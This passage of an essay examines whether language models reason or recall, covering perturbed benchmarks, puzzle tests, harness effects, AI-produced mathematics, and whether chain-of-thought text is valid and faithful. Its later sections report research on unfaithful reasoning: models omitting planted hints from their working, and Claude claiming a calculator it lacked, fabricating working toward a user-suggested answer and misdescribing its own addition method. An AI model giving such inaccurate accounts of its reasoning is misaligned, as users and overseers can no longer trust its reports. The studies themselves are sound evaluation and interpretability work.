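Both sides can dispute part of the result. A defender of the model can say that base 9 is harder because its sums have more digits on average, and that people brought up on base 10 would make mistakes too. Wu and colleagues argue that people would manage given enough time, but they didn't test any people. A sceptic can say that even the successes overstate the model's ability, because the internet contains plenty of arithmetic in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use. When given no examples, GPT-4 did better in those bases than in 9 and 11, although 9 and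 11 are closer to 10.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) addresses the objection about difficulty by making well-known puzzles easier. For example, the puzzle about a farmer who must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage would become trivial if his boat had room for everything. Models that solved the original puzzles often failed on the trivial versions, and their errors followed the original solutions. Recall can explain this pattern, but greater difficulty can't, since the new versions are easier.

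"Counterfactual" also covers different kinds of task. *Executable Counterfactuals* points out that in Wu and colleagues' arithmetic the model only has to apply a stated change. A stricter counterfactual also requires inferring something hidden. Suppose Ann paid $14 for three pens at $2 each plus a notebook. To find what she would have paid if pens cost $3, one must first work out that the notebook cost $8, then add $9 for the pens to get $17. On problems built from GSM8K, GPT-4o got 93.1 per cent right when it only had to apply a change and 68.6 per cent when it had to infer a hidden quantity first.

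Newer models still have trouble with open-ended questions of this sort. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tested six of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on tracing the long-run consequences of a changed premise. It found all six far from perfect, though better on scientific and technical scenarios. Because such questions have no single right answer, a poor response is weaker evidence about recall than a wrong sum in base 9.

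### Changing the numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates. They produced 50 versions of each by filling in new names and numbers while keeping the rules for solving it the same. A model that has stored the original questions should do worse on the new versions.

Most of the 25 models did worse. Google's Gemma2-9B fell from 87 to 79.1 per cent, and OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, from 96 to 92.7. GPT-4o hardly changed, from 95 to 94.9. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation, and hypothesised that current models try to replicate steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

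The drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than it looks. A score of 96 per cent on 100 questions has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.96 \times 0.04}{100}} \approx 0.02$$

or about 2 percentage points, so o1-preview's fall of 3.3 points could easily be chance. Mirzadeh and colleagues had treated the scores on the original questions as exact. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected that those questions are a sample too, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concede in an appendix that on this view their results are not statistically significant. *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* (2026) re-evaluated 20 models with a method that allows for some questions being harder than others, and found a significant effect in only 8. The new versions also contained larger numbers, which explained some or all of the decline in several of those cases. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned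 patterns.

Another experiment in *GSM-Symbolic* added irrelevant clauses to the questions and found a much larger effect. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With these clauses added, accuracy fell to 63.1 per cent for GPT-4o and 77.4 per cent for o1-preview. Putting eight worked versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, did not restore the accuracy of the models that Mirzadeh and colleagues highlighted, although some weaker models improved a lot.

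Chance can't account for a fall of 30 points, but the wording of the questions might explain some of it. One asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each, and a careful adult might wonder why the donation is there. School problems also teach children to use every number. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no results from people, so nobody can say how many of the failures are specific to models. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which compared ways of prompting a model on the same templates, recommends giving human solvers the problems that the model fails with every method.

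The 2024 results no longer describe strong models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) altered the same 100 problems in several ways. When the alteration added irrelevant context, only the performance of GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, collapsed. Most changes of wording and format also had little effect on the stronger models. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) reworded high-school mathematics problems for 34 models. Smaller models lost 9 to 11 per cent, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed comparatively stable.

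That recovery may mean that the newer models handle problems more generally, or that their developers trained them on problems like these. The *GSM-Symbolic* questions have been public since 2024, and *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* warns that models may by now have memorised them. Developers can also train models to ignore irrelevant details. Yang, Huang and colleagues found in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* that training on problems with strong distractors improved performance even on types of problem outside the training set. The kiwi questions are less likely to have leaked because Apple, where most of the researchers worked, did not release them. But *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* notes that anyone repeating the test has to write new ones, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.

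### Longer puzzles and the "Illusion of Thinking" dispute

If a model's success on easy problems comes from having seen similar ones, it should fail as the problems get longer. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by adding conditions to problems. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. Adding a lower rate of $0.30 after 25 minutes reduces the total to $24, and adding a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10 reduces it to $18. With each added condition, the accuracy of Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini fell further, from 82.1 to 64.8 to 44.8 per cent. The researchers took this accelerating decline as a sign that models match patterns. But in the same table, o1-preview's accuracy went from 92.7 to 95.4 to 94.0 per cent.

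In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, by Shojaee and colleagues, also at Apple, took the idea much further. They used four puzzles whose size they could set exactly. In the Tower of Hanoi, the shortest solution for N discs takes $2^N - 1$ moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves and 10 discs take 1,023. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross in a small boat, with restrictions on who may be together. A simulator checked every move.

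*A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"* (Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan, 2025) summarises the findings of Shojaee and colleagues before disputing them. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on small puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized ones, and beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to zero. Near that point, the reasoning models began to generate fewer intermediate tokens, although they were far below their token limits. They failed at about the same size even when the prompt included the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. Shojaee and colleagues inferred a fundamental limit in how these models scale.

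Critics replied that the experiment's design had caused much of the failure. Solving the puzzle with 13 discs takes 8,191 moves. At about 8 tokens per move, the answer needs about 65,528 tokens, so no model could have written it within the limit of 64,000. Alex Lawsen, an early critic, pointed out that Shojaee and colleagues had also counted as failures River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution.

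Both points are correct, but they don't explain the failures on smaller puzzles. A ten-disc solution needs only about 8,200 tokens, and the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already collapsed by that size. The model also failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, although it could complete the 31 moves for five discs. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that examples of River Crossing with more than two pairs may be rare on the web, but they could not check this against the training data.

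Small errors could also add up, as in long multiplication. Khan and colleagues calculate that a model that gets each move right 99.99 per cent of the time would complete 13 discs less than 45 per cent of the time. On the smaller puzzles, an accuracy of 99.7 per cent per move gives

$$0.997^{31} \approx 0.91 \qquad 0.997^{255} \approx 0.46 \qquad 0.997^{1023} \approx 0.05$$

for 5, 8 and 10 discs. A tester can separate random slips from a limit on reasoning by estimating the error rate on short puzzles and predicting the whole curve. A decline much steeper than the prediction would count against random slips. A decline that matches it would count against a special limit on reasoning.

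Khan and colleagues mainly object that the models had no tools. In their own trial without tools, OpenAI's o4-mini failed at River Crossing with five pairs and sometimes concluded that solvable puzzles were impossible. When o4-mini and GPT-4o could write and run Python programs, both solved the puzzle for up to five pairs, typically by having the program search all possible sequences of crossings. With 20 pairs and a boat for four, GPT-4o produced an invalid solution. The first plan from o4-mini was also wrong, but it found the error by simulating the plan, then generated a different one that worked.

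A few sessions with two models can't establish much. Recall could also explain much of the success with five pairs, because such search programs are common in textbooks. The recovery with 20 pairs is more interesting because it depended on the result of a test the model had just run.

Khan and colleagues conclude that the models failed at execution and not at reasoning. Whether this defends the models depends on how reasoning is defined. Lawrence and Maasch define it as the exact application of rules, so by their definition a model that has the algorithm but can't carry it out is failing to reason. When the model has tools, it chooses and checks the rules, and the Python interpreter applies them exactly. A person who writes a program to solve the same puzzle gets credit for choosing the rules, so it would be odd to give the model none. But a statement that the model solved the puzzle then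 needs to mention the interpreter.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

A tester can also build problems that resemble published material as little as possible. This is the purpose of ARC-AGI-3, the latest version of the puzzles that Chollet introduced in 2019. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions. The player has to experiment to learn what each action does and what counts as winning, and the score depends on how many actions this takes compared with human players. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, keeps the games used for scoring private.

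People can solve every game. The foundation's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026, revised in April), reports that the best model at release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50 per cent. In July, the foundation reported 30.16 per cent for Claude Opus 5. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026), the foundation published two scores for the same model on the same day, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent.

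The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. The harness turns the state of the game into input for the model, decides how much of the history to include, and carries out the chosen action. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model and which the foundation treats as the fair comparison. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that had features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

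The model's parameters were presumably identical in both runs, so the gap measures a difference between two systems, each consisting of a model and a harness. A headline in The Next Web (September 2026), *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, goes too far, because a harness without a capable model would score close to nothing, and the Standard run also used a harness. A person who can do a long calculation only with a notepad is still the one doing it, but we would want to know about the notepad before comparing them with someone else.

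Experimenters could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the features by running several models in both harnesses. If a much weaker model also came close to 100 per cent with OpenAI's features, the features would explain most of the result. If it stayed near zero, Astra's own abilities would matter more. Under Chollet's measure, what the engineers knew also matters. General features for handling long histories count as part of a system that any user might run, but features designed around the structure of these particular games would count as prior knowledge supplied by the developer.

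Scores rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent in six months, so anyone who said in March that language models could not learn the rules of an unfamiliar game was wrong. The rise doesn't show that each game was outside Astra's training distribution, because developers can build thousands of small games in a similar style and train on them, and OpenAI has not published what it trained Astra on. A defender can answer that such training is practice, not recall, as long as the scored games have different rules. But the amount of practice still matters under Chollet's definition, and outsiders don't know how much Astra had.

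### New mathematics

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Mathematicians wrote them for the test, and a program can check the answers. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, September 2026) reports that the best score at the launch in July 2025 was about 5 per cent of 50 problems. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the last problem that no AI system had solved. The two scores come from different sets, because Epoch had meanwhile corrected errors in the benchmark and reduced Tier 4 to 43 problems, but these changes are too small to account for the rise.

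The problems were new to the public, but the people who wrote them knew the answers. Contamination also remains possible. Epoch disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had funded the original FrontierMath and had access to a large share of its problems and solutions.

If nobody has solved a problem, its solution can't be in the training data, but a problem listed as open may have a published solution that people have overlooked. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, many of them unsolved, and Epoch also has a set of open problems for testing AI. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the main website on them, explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions he didn't know about. Finding them was useful, but GPT-5 had not reached a new conclusion.

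A stronger case came in January 2026 with Erdős problem 728. GPT-5.2 produced an argument, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The mathematician Terence Tao said AI had solved the problem more or less autonomously. He added that nobody had found the result in the literature, but people had found similar results with similar proofs.

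On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Next Web reported that they include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, two of the most studied subjects in mathematics. Many of the manuscripts come with Lean proofs. OpenAI says the others could contain errors. Independent mathematicians can't have refereed 722 manuscripts in a day, so as of 7 October the results without Lean proofs still need to be checked.

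A Lean proof shows that the conclusion follows from the definitions and assumptions in the file. Readers still have to check that the formal statement matches the theorem it is meant to express. The proof also doesn't show how the system found it. With an automatic checker, a company can generate any number of attempts and publish the ones that pass. The 722 manuscripts would be more informative about the model if OpenAI also reported how many problems it tried and how often it failed.

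If a result is new to everyone, the model can't have recalled it, whatever was in the training data. This is the only case in which an outsider can rule out recall of the result without seeing the data. But the model may have recalled everything it used to reach the result. Suppose one paper proves that every object of type A has property B, and another, in a different field, proves that B implies C. Someone who has read both can conclude that every A has property C. That theorem is new even though each step is in the literature. Tao's remark about similar proofs suggests that problem 728 was partly a case of this.

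Much of human mathematics recombines known methods. Karatsuba's fast multiplication, for example, combines an algebraic identity known for centuries with the old trick of splitting a problem into smaller ones of the same kind. If a sceptic says a model's new proof is recombination and not reasoning because its methods have precedents, the same standard would exclude Karatsuba and nearly everyone else. DataAlchemy's models failed at recombination, but new theorems with checked proofs are good evidence that some models can combine known steps in ways their training data does not contain.

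### Separate claims and what would refute them

"The model reasons" can mean several different claims, but people on both sides of these disputes often treat it as one. One model's failure at base-9 arithmetic then seems to contradict another model's proof in Lean, although the two results concern different abilities. The table separates the claims and lists an observation that would refute each one.

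| Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The system solves a stated kind of problem at a stated rate, with stated tools and limits | A clearly lower rate on a fresh sample under the same conditions |
| Its success doesn't depend on having stored these particular answers | A large drop on equally hard versions with new details, or the old answer to an edited question |
| It can apply a familiar procedure under unfamiliar rules | A large drop when the rules change, although the system passes a check that it has taken in the change and the task is no harder |
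| It can carry a procedure through to longer problems | A decline much steeper than its error rate per step predicts, within its output limit |
| It can work out the rules of an unfamiliar environment | Failure in new environments that people master without instructions |
| It has reached a result that nobody had before | An earlier source for the result, or an error in the proof |
| It always applies a named rule exactly | A single wrong application |
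| It reasons as people do | Nothing, until someone names a respect in which the process must be similar |

None of these claims means that the problem was outside the training distribution. When the training data is undisclosed, only the developer can test that directly, and even the developer would have to decide which variants count as the same problem. Outsiders can still test these claims, which are also closer to what most users want to know. Someone who relies on a model for tax questions cares whether it will handle an unusual return, not whether the return resembles one in the data.

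Evidence for one claim doesn't necessarily support another. GPT-4 got nearly every two-digit sum right in base 10 and most of them wrong in base 9. A system that proves new theorems may still subtract the smaller kiwis from a total when their size is irrelevant. Song and colleagues distinguish a model that fails at a task from one whose performance seems adequate but changes with minor variations. A single test at one setting can't detect that instability.

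### Why behaviour can't expose a perfect reasoning zombie

People sometimes make the claim in the last row of the table when they mean that the model is a reasoning zombie. Lawrence and Maasch argue that researchers can often tell imperfect zombies from true reasoners, and testing a model on altered problems is one way to do this.

A perfect reasoning zombie is beyond any such test, for a simple reason:

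1. By definition, it would respond exactly as a true reasoner would in every circumstance.
2. A behavioural test assigns a verdict on the basis of responses alone.
3. The zombie and the reasoner give the same responses, so every behavioural test must assign them the same verdict.

Harder questions don't help, because the argument covers every possible question. Only evidence about the internal computation could separate the two.

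This limits sceptics as much as enthusiasts. If someone says that a model would still not be reasoning even if it passed every conceivable test, no behaviour could refute the claim. They may be right, but they can't cite the model's failures in base 9 as evidence, because they would hold the same view if it had succeeded. Lawrence and Maasch warn that claims about reasoning become unfalsifiable when nobody defines the word, and that applies equally to claims that a model does not reason.

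### Fixing the criteria before the test

Either side in this dispute can explain most results in its own favour. A sceptic can attribute a success to contamination, and an enthusiast can attribute a failure to a bad prompt, a short output limit or missing tools. Each of these explanations has been correct at least once, but problems arise when people choose among them after seeing the score.

Probability theory shows why the order matters. By Bayes' rule, a result E should change the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it:

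$$\frac{P(\text{works out} \mid E)}{P(\text{recalls} \mid E)} = \frac{P(\text{works out})}{P(\text{recalls})} \times \frac{P(E \mid \text{works out})}{P(E \mid \text{recalls})}$$

Suppose a model that works out its answers has a 0.95 probability of scoring high on an old public benchmark, and a model that recalls them has a 0.9 probability. A high score then barely changes the odds that a model is working out its answers rather than recalling them. If the probabilities on fresh problems are 0.8 and 0.05, a high score there multiplies those odds by 16. Anyone who decides afterwards that recall would have produced the same score on the fresh problems has raised the 0.05 to 0.8, so the score no longer favors either explanation, and if they do this every time, no result can change their mind.

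Researchers can address this by writing down the probabilities, or at least the verdicts, in advance. For an altered-problem test, they would publish how they generate the variants, how large a drop in score counts as evidence of recall, how many questions they need to detect it, and how people do on the same questions. For a puzzle test, they would first confirm that every instance has a solution that fits within the output limit. For a system with a harness, they would name the harness and tools, who designed them, and whether the designers had seen similar tasks. They would also set the number of attempts and report every attempt.

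Critics who expect a model to fail on a new set of games should also say, before anyone runs the test, what score would change their mind and under which harness. If the model passes, they may still argue that the test was poor and propose a better one. This is ordinary scientific revision, like replacing touch with the thermometer, provided they accept that the model has met the old criterion.

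## Whether the text before an answer records the model's thinking

Developers call a reasoning model's intermediate tokens its thinking. Whether that name is accurate depends on whether the tokens improve the answer, whether the steps are correct and lead to the answer (trace validity), and whether the text describes what actually determined the answer (faithfulness).

Steps can be valid without being faithful, as when a student copies an answer from the back of the book and writes a correct derivation above it. They can also be faithful but invalid, as when a student believes that 7 × 8 is 54 and builds the rest of the solution on it.

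The debate about intermediate tokens is over their validity and faithfulness. Hardly anyone disputes that they help, since Wei and colleagues used them to more than double some scores in 2022.

### The case against "thoughts"

Kambhampati and colleagues object to reading intermediate tokens as a record of how a model reached its answer, because they consider fluent working poor evidence of that. Models learn from human text that includes a great deal of scratch work, so they will produce phrases like "hmm" and "wait a minute" whether or not the phrases serve the same purpose as they do for people. DeepSeek's R1 can write pages about a very small problem, and nobody has a reliable way to check such text for soundness. Readers read parts of it, recognise familiar phrases and conclude that the reasoning sounds plausible.

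Kambhampati and colleagues ask whether the question and the intermediate tokens lead to the solution by any logic that a person could follow. They set aside whether the reasoning is human-like, which they consider hard to define. Their position is more modest than the paper's title suggests. It covers only the raw tokens, and excludes both the summaries that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic display instead and the instructions that a model sends to other software, which must have a definite meaning for the software to work. They accept that some passages may correspond to reasoning, but say that this may be accidental and that users can't rely on it.

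They offer a speculative alternative, which treats the tokens as an addition to the prompt. For a task T there may be some extra text PA that makes a correct solution more likely:

$$P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T + PA), T)) > P(\text{Sol}(\text{LLM}(T), T))$$

Here LLM(x) is the model's output for input x, and Sol(y, T) means that y solves T. On this view, training teaches the model to generate a useful PA, which need not make sense to a reader. But the inequality would also hold if PA were a flawless derivation, so it describes how much the tokens help without explaining why. The case against calling them "thoughts" therefore depends on experiments that check the steps.

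### Checking a model's search step by step

Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University ran such experiments on mazes. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid, writing out a search before the path. The training examples came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells it has discovered and a closed list of cells it has dealt with. For each cell n it calculates

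$$f(n) = g(n) + h(n)$$

where g is the number of moves from the start and h is the distance to the goal, ignoring walls. It repeatedly takes the open cell with the smallest f, closes it and adds its neighbours to the open list, until it reaches the goal.

Suppose the start is at (1, 3) and the goal at (2, 5). The start has g = 0 and h = 1 + 2 = 3, so the trace first records that A* created cell (1, 3) with costs 0 and 3. If the cell above is free, A* then creates (1, 4) with costs 1 and 2. Every line of the trace has one meaning, so a program can replay it and flag any illegal step, such as entering a wall or closing a cell that isn't on the open list. The program also checks that the search leads to the path the model gives. Nobody can run these checks on the English that R1 writes.

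The models had about 380 million parameters, and each trained on 500,000 mazes. One trained on mazes without loops, generated by Wilson's algorithm. It found a correct path in 79.9 per cent of new mazes of this kind, and 97.7 per cent of those paths came after a valid trace. Another trained on grids with randomly placed walls. It found a correct path in 56.2 per cent of new grids, and 81.1 per cent of those paths came after a valid trace.

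Valmeekam and colleagues report a pronounced lack of correlation between correct solutions and valid traces. This claim is too strong for the first model, whose correct paths nearly always came with a valid trace. The checker is also strict, since one illegal step in 3,000 tokens invalidates the whole trace. Still, in almost a fifth of the second model's successes, the written search did not properly lead to the path.

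The link was weaker on harder mazes. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a further model on 50,000 loop-free mazes whose A* traces were between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens long. Within that range, 87.9 per cent of its correct paths had valid traces. For mazes needing 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found a correct path only 16.2 per cent of the time, and only 51.8 per cent of those had valid traces. Longer traces offer more chances for a slip, but this can't explain the whole fall. If the risk per token had stayed the same as for a typical trace of 2,250 tokens, the share of valid traces at 4,250 tokens would have been roughly

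$$0.879^{4250/2250} \approx 0.78$$

### Traces from the wrong maze

Valmeekam and colleagues then shuffled the traces among the training examples. Each example still had a maze and its correct path, but the search trace between them came from a different maze. If traces help models by teaching them to search, models trained on the shuffled traces should have performed very poorly. The table gives the percentage of correct paths. The caves are open, looping spaces that neither kind of model trained on.

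| Trained on | Text before the path | Loop-free mazes | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free mazes | None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free mazes | Search of the same maze | 79.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Loop-free mazes | Search of another maze | 83.3 | 11.7 | 0.2 |
| Random walls | Search of the same maze | 40.8 | 62.1 | 56.2 |
| Random walls | Search of another maze | 45.8 | 95.4 | 89.1 |

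When the models with swapped traces found a correct path, the trace was never valid, yet these models did better than the others in almost every test. On one further type of loop-free maze, the model trained on correct traces of loop-free mazes did slightly better, by 54.0 to 52.6 per cent. So writing text before its answer can greatly improve a model's results, even if the text has nothing to do with the problem.

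The models with correct traces may still have used what they wrote. In their training data, the path could be read off the search, so they may have learned to get it from there, and then any mistake in the search would spoil the path. In the swapped data, the search was unrelated to the maze, so those models had to get the path from the maze itself. This would explain why they did better on unfamiliar mazes. It would also explain why accuracy first fell when only some of the traces were swapped, then rose again as the share of swapped traces approached 100 per cent. A model trained on a mixture can't distinguish the searches it should use from the swapped ones.

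Valmeekam and colleagues conclude from the same dip that consistent traces matter more than correct ones. One could test between the explanations by altering a trace halfway through and letting the model continue. If the model normally derives the path from the search, the path should change too.

It is less clear why irrelevant text raised accuracy from 10 to 83 per cent. Traces give a model far more text about mazes to learn from than paths alone do. They also give the network thousands of extra token positions at which to compute before it outputs a path. Wei and colleagues found no benefit from rows of dots, but they had not trained their models to use the dots.

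### Rewards, length and easy mazes

Reinforcement learning doesn't reliably make the traces more valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues trained the random-wall model further this way, its accuracy on random-wall mazes rose from 56.2 to 89.1 per cent, but the share of its correct paths with valid traces fell from 81.1 to 43.4 per cent. The model trained on loop-free mazes became more accurate, and the share of its traces that were valid stayed high. The model trained on swapped traces reached 99.5 per cent accuracy on loop-free mazes, still without producing a valid trace. One would expect this if the reward depends only on the answer, as DeepSeek's mostly did.

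The length of a trace can also mislead. On loop-free mazes, the model trained on them wrote longer traces when A* needed a longer search, with a rank correlation of 0.98 (1 would mean exactly the same order). On random-wall mazes the correlation was 0.02, but the model solved none of them, so that figure covers only failed attempts.

In a simpler test, the researchers gave the model 100 grids whose start and goal lay in open space, so that A* would hardly have to search. The model solved 5 and often kept writing until it reached its 32,000-token limit. A long trace was a sign that a problem was unfamiliar, even if it was easy. A user who sees that a model "thought" for two minutes can't assume that the question was hard or that the model dealt with it thoroughly.

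DeepSeek treated the growing length of R1-Zero's outputs as a sign that the model was learning to reason. Kambhampati and colleagues think the training method itself encourages length, because it spreads one reward evenly over all the tokens in an output. For example, a penalty of 0.6 comes to 0.006 per token in a wrong output of 100 tokens but only 0.0006 per token in one of 1,000, so the update penalizes each token less in the longer output.

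### Wrong steps in question answering

Because mazes are very different from the questions people ask chatbots, Kambhampati and colleagues also describe a study in which Bhambri and others in the group fine-tuned Llama and Qwen models to answer questions in words. The models had already trained on ordinary text. The researchers divided each question into smaller ones with checkable answers. They used two sets of training examples with the same correct final answers, one with correct steps and the other with deliberately incorrect steps.

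Models trained on the correct steps often produced wrong steps followed by a right answer, and they gave fewer right answers overall than models trained on the incorrect steps. Another group found that a smaller model improved at mathematics and programming after training on a stronger model's solutions, even when most of the mathematical operations in those solutions were wrong.

These studies show that valid steps aren't necessary for the improvement. They are weaker evidence about models that haven't been trained on wrong steps. Fine-tuning on wrong steps paired with correct answers trains a model not to base its answer on the steps, and a model with enough earlier training can answer correctly without them.

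Steps that help a model may be of little use to people. Bhambri and colleagues trained models on different kinds of traces, and the models trained on R1's long, meandering traces were the most accurate. People in the study rated those traces the least interpretable.

### The "aha moment"

One of R1's best-known outputs contains the word "aha" partway through a solution. DeepSeek presented this as one of the most impressive behaviours it had observed, because the word seemed to mark a sudden realisation. People say "aha" when something has just changed in their minds, but Kambhampati and colleagues reply that the model has no such internal state to change. The computation after the word differs from the computation before it only because the text is one token longer.

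They are right that generating "aha" adds only that token to what the model has to work with. But something must have made "aha" a likely next token at that point. The network might have computed from the text so far that an earlier step was wrong, making both "aha" and a correction more likely. Or it might have detected no error, and "aha" was likely only because the phrase is common at such points in human writing.

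The word "aha" alone doesn't show whether a model has noticed a mistake. A researcher could insert errors into some solutions and see whether "aha" appears more often after them than after correct steps. They could also delete the word and see whether the model still changes course. If it does, "aha" was at most a result of the correction, much as it is in people. If it doesn't, the word helps produce the correction, though not necessarily in the way a reader imagines.

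### What written steps can contribute

One objection to the maze experiments is that small models trained to imitate a search algorithm may not represent large reasoning models. To address this, Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 8B, an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters, and report largely consistent results. This only partly answers the objection, because fine-tuning on artificial traces trains the model to produce a kind of text whether or not that text helps it reach an answer. R1-Zero's training instead reinforced the model's own successful attempts, so it had more opportunity to select steps that help.

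Mathematical results also give reason to expect written steps to matter. A transformer's fixed number of layers limits how many operations it can carry out in sequence before it must output a token. Merrill and Sabharwal, like Zhou and his colleagues, proved that intermediate tokens therefore extend what it can compute.

Suppose someone running a shell game swaps five cups many times and then asks where the ball is. Computer scientists believe that no transformer of fixed size can answer in a single pass if the game is long enough. But a model that writes down the new arrangement after each swap only has to work out one swap at a time.

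Such theorems don't require the text to be readable. The model could record the cups in English, in digits or in a code that looks like nonsense, as long as the text contains the necessary information. The theorems count against the view that intermediate tokens play no part in computing the answer, but they are no evidence that the text means what it appears to mean. They also can't explain the swapped traces, because a search of a different maze contains no information about the one to be solved.

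Experiments on larger models suggest that at least some of the text helps produce the answer. Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found that some written steps causally affect a reasoning model's answer. Nadgir and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B kept most of its accuracy when given the last 70 tokens of its working but lost all of it when given 70 random tokens. Kambhampati and colleagues object only to treating the tokens as an explanation for users, and they exempt research like this on how the tokens help the model.

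### Testing for faithfulness

Even when the steps in the text affect the answer, the text may leave out something else that affected it. To test for this, a researcher can add an influence to the prompt and check whether the model mentions it. Suppose a model usually chooses B in a multiple-choice question. The researcher adds a remark that a colleague thinks the answer is C, and the model now usually chooses C. If the model argues for C on other grounds and never mentions the colleague, the text has left out something that affected the answer.

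Chen and colleagues reported in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) that the text before an answer is not always faithful. Kambhampati and colleagues remark that this surprised people only because they had assumed the tokens were a record of reasoning.

Planted hints can reveal that a model's text omits something that influenced its answer, but the rate of omission for hints may not match the rate for influences in ordinary use. Researchers also have to know what to plant. They have to examine the computation itself to find an influence that nobody suspected or to check that a step took place as described. Lawrence and Maasch's definition of reasoning also requires this kind of evidence because it concerns the process.

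### Tracing the computation

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic tried to trace in detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024, produces its outputs. The individual neurons in such a network mostly respond to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a replacement model in which 30 million "features" stand in for part of the network. Many features respond to one recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers graphed which features strengthened which others on the way to the output. Because the graph describes the replacement model, they treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by changing the corresponding activity in Claude itself.

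Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude output "Austin" without any intermediate tokens. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, Claude output other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, it output "Sacramento".

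If Claude had only stored the sentence about Dallas and Austin, putting in California should not have produced its capital. So the model used an intermediate result, though the word "Texas" appeared nowhere in the text. The graph also contained a more direct route from Dallas to Austin, which suggests that recall and a two-step derivation both contributed to the answer.

In another experiment, Claude followed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a rhyming line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before Claude began the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a different line, ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the next line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. Here "plans" means that a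 representation of the last word influences the words before it, which researchers can check. They found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude doesn't always choose the rhyme in advance.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude described a different method from the one it had used to add 36 and 59. One set of features computed that the sum was near 92, another computed that it ended in 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The researchers suggest that Claude learned to give such explanations from human text and learned to add by a separate process.

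That explanation is valid but unfaithful. However, Claude gave it after the answer, so its words weren't intermediate tokens. People also give mistaken accounts of how they reached a conclusion when asked afterwards. The example is good evidence against trusting a model's later description of its method, but weaker evidence about the working it writes before an answer.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined Claude's written working on two problems. In one, Claude had to compute the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed it using the square root of 64, as its text implied. In the other, it had to find the cosine of 23,423, which it can't compute directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, which it didn't have, and the researchers found no sign of a real calculation. They then added a remark that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The problem required multiplying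 the cosine by 5, and the graph showed Claude dividing the suggested 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it wrote down as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the working changed to match it, whereas in the square root problem the working reached the correct answer whatever the user suggested.

A model's working can therefore be faithful on one problem and unfaithful on the next, though both are written in the same confident style. A reader can't tell which is which from the text alone.

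Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge serious limits to the method. It gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. The replacement model only approximates the original, and it doesn't explain why attention, the part of the network that moves information between tokens, draws on some tokens rather than others, so they can't say why Claude used the suggested answer. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) write in *Understanding Large Language Models* that language models implement circuits supporting multi-step symbolic reasoning. The interventions support this for the prompts that researchers have traced, but not as a general description of how models answer questions.

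### Reading unwritten steps

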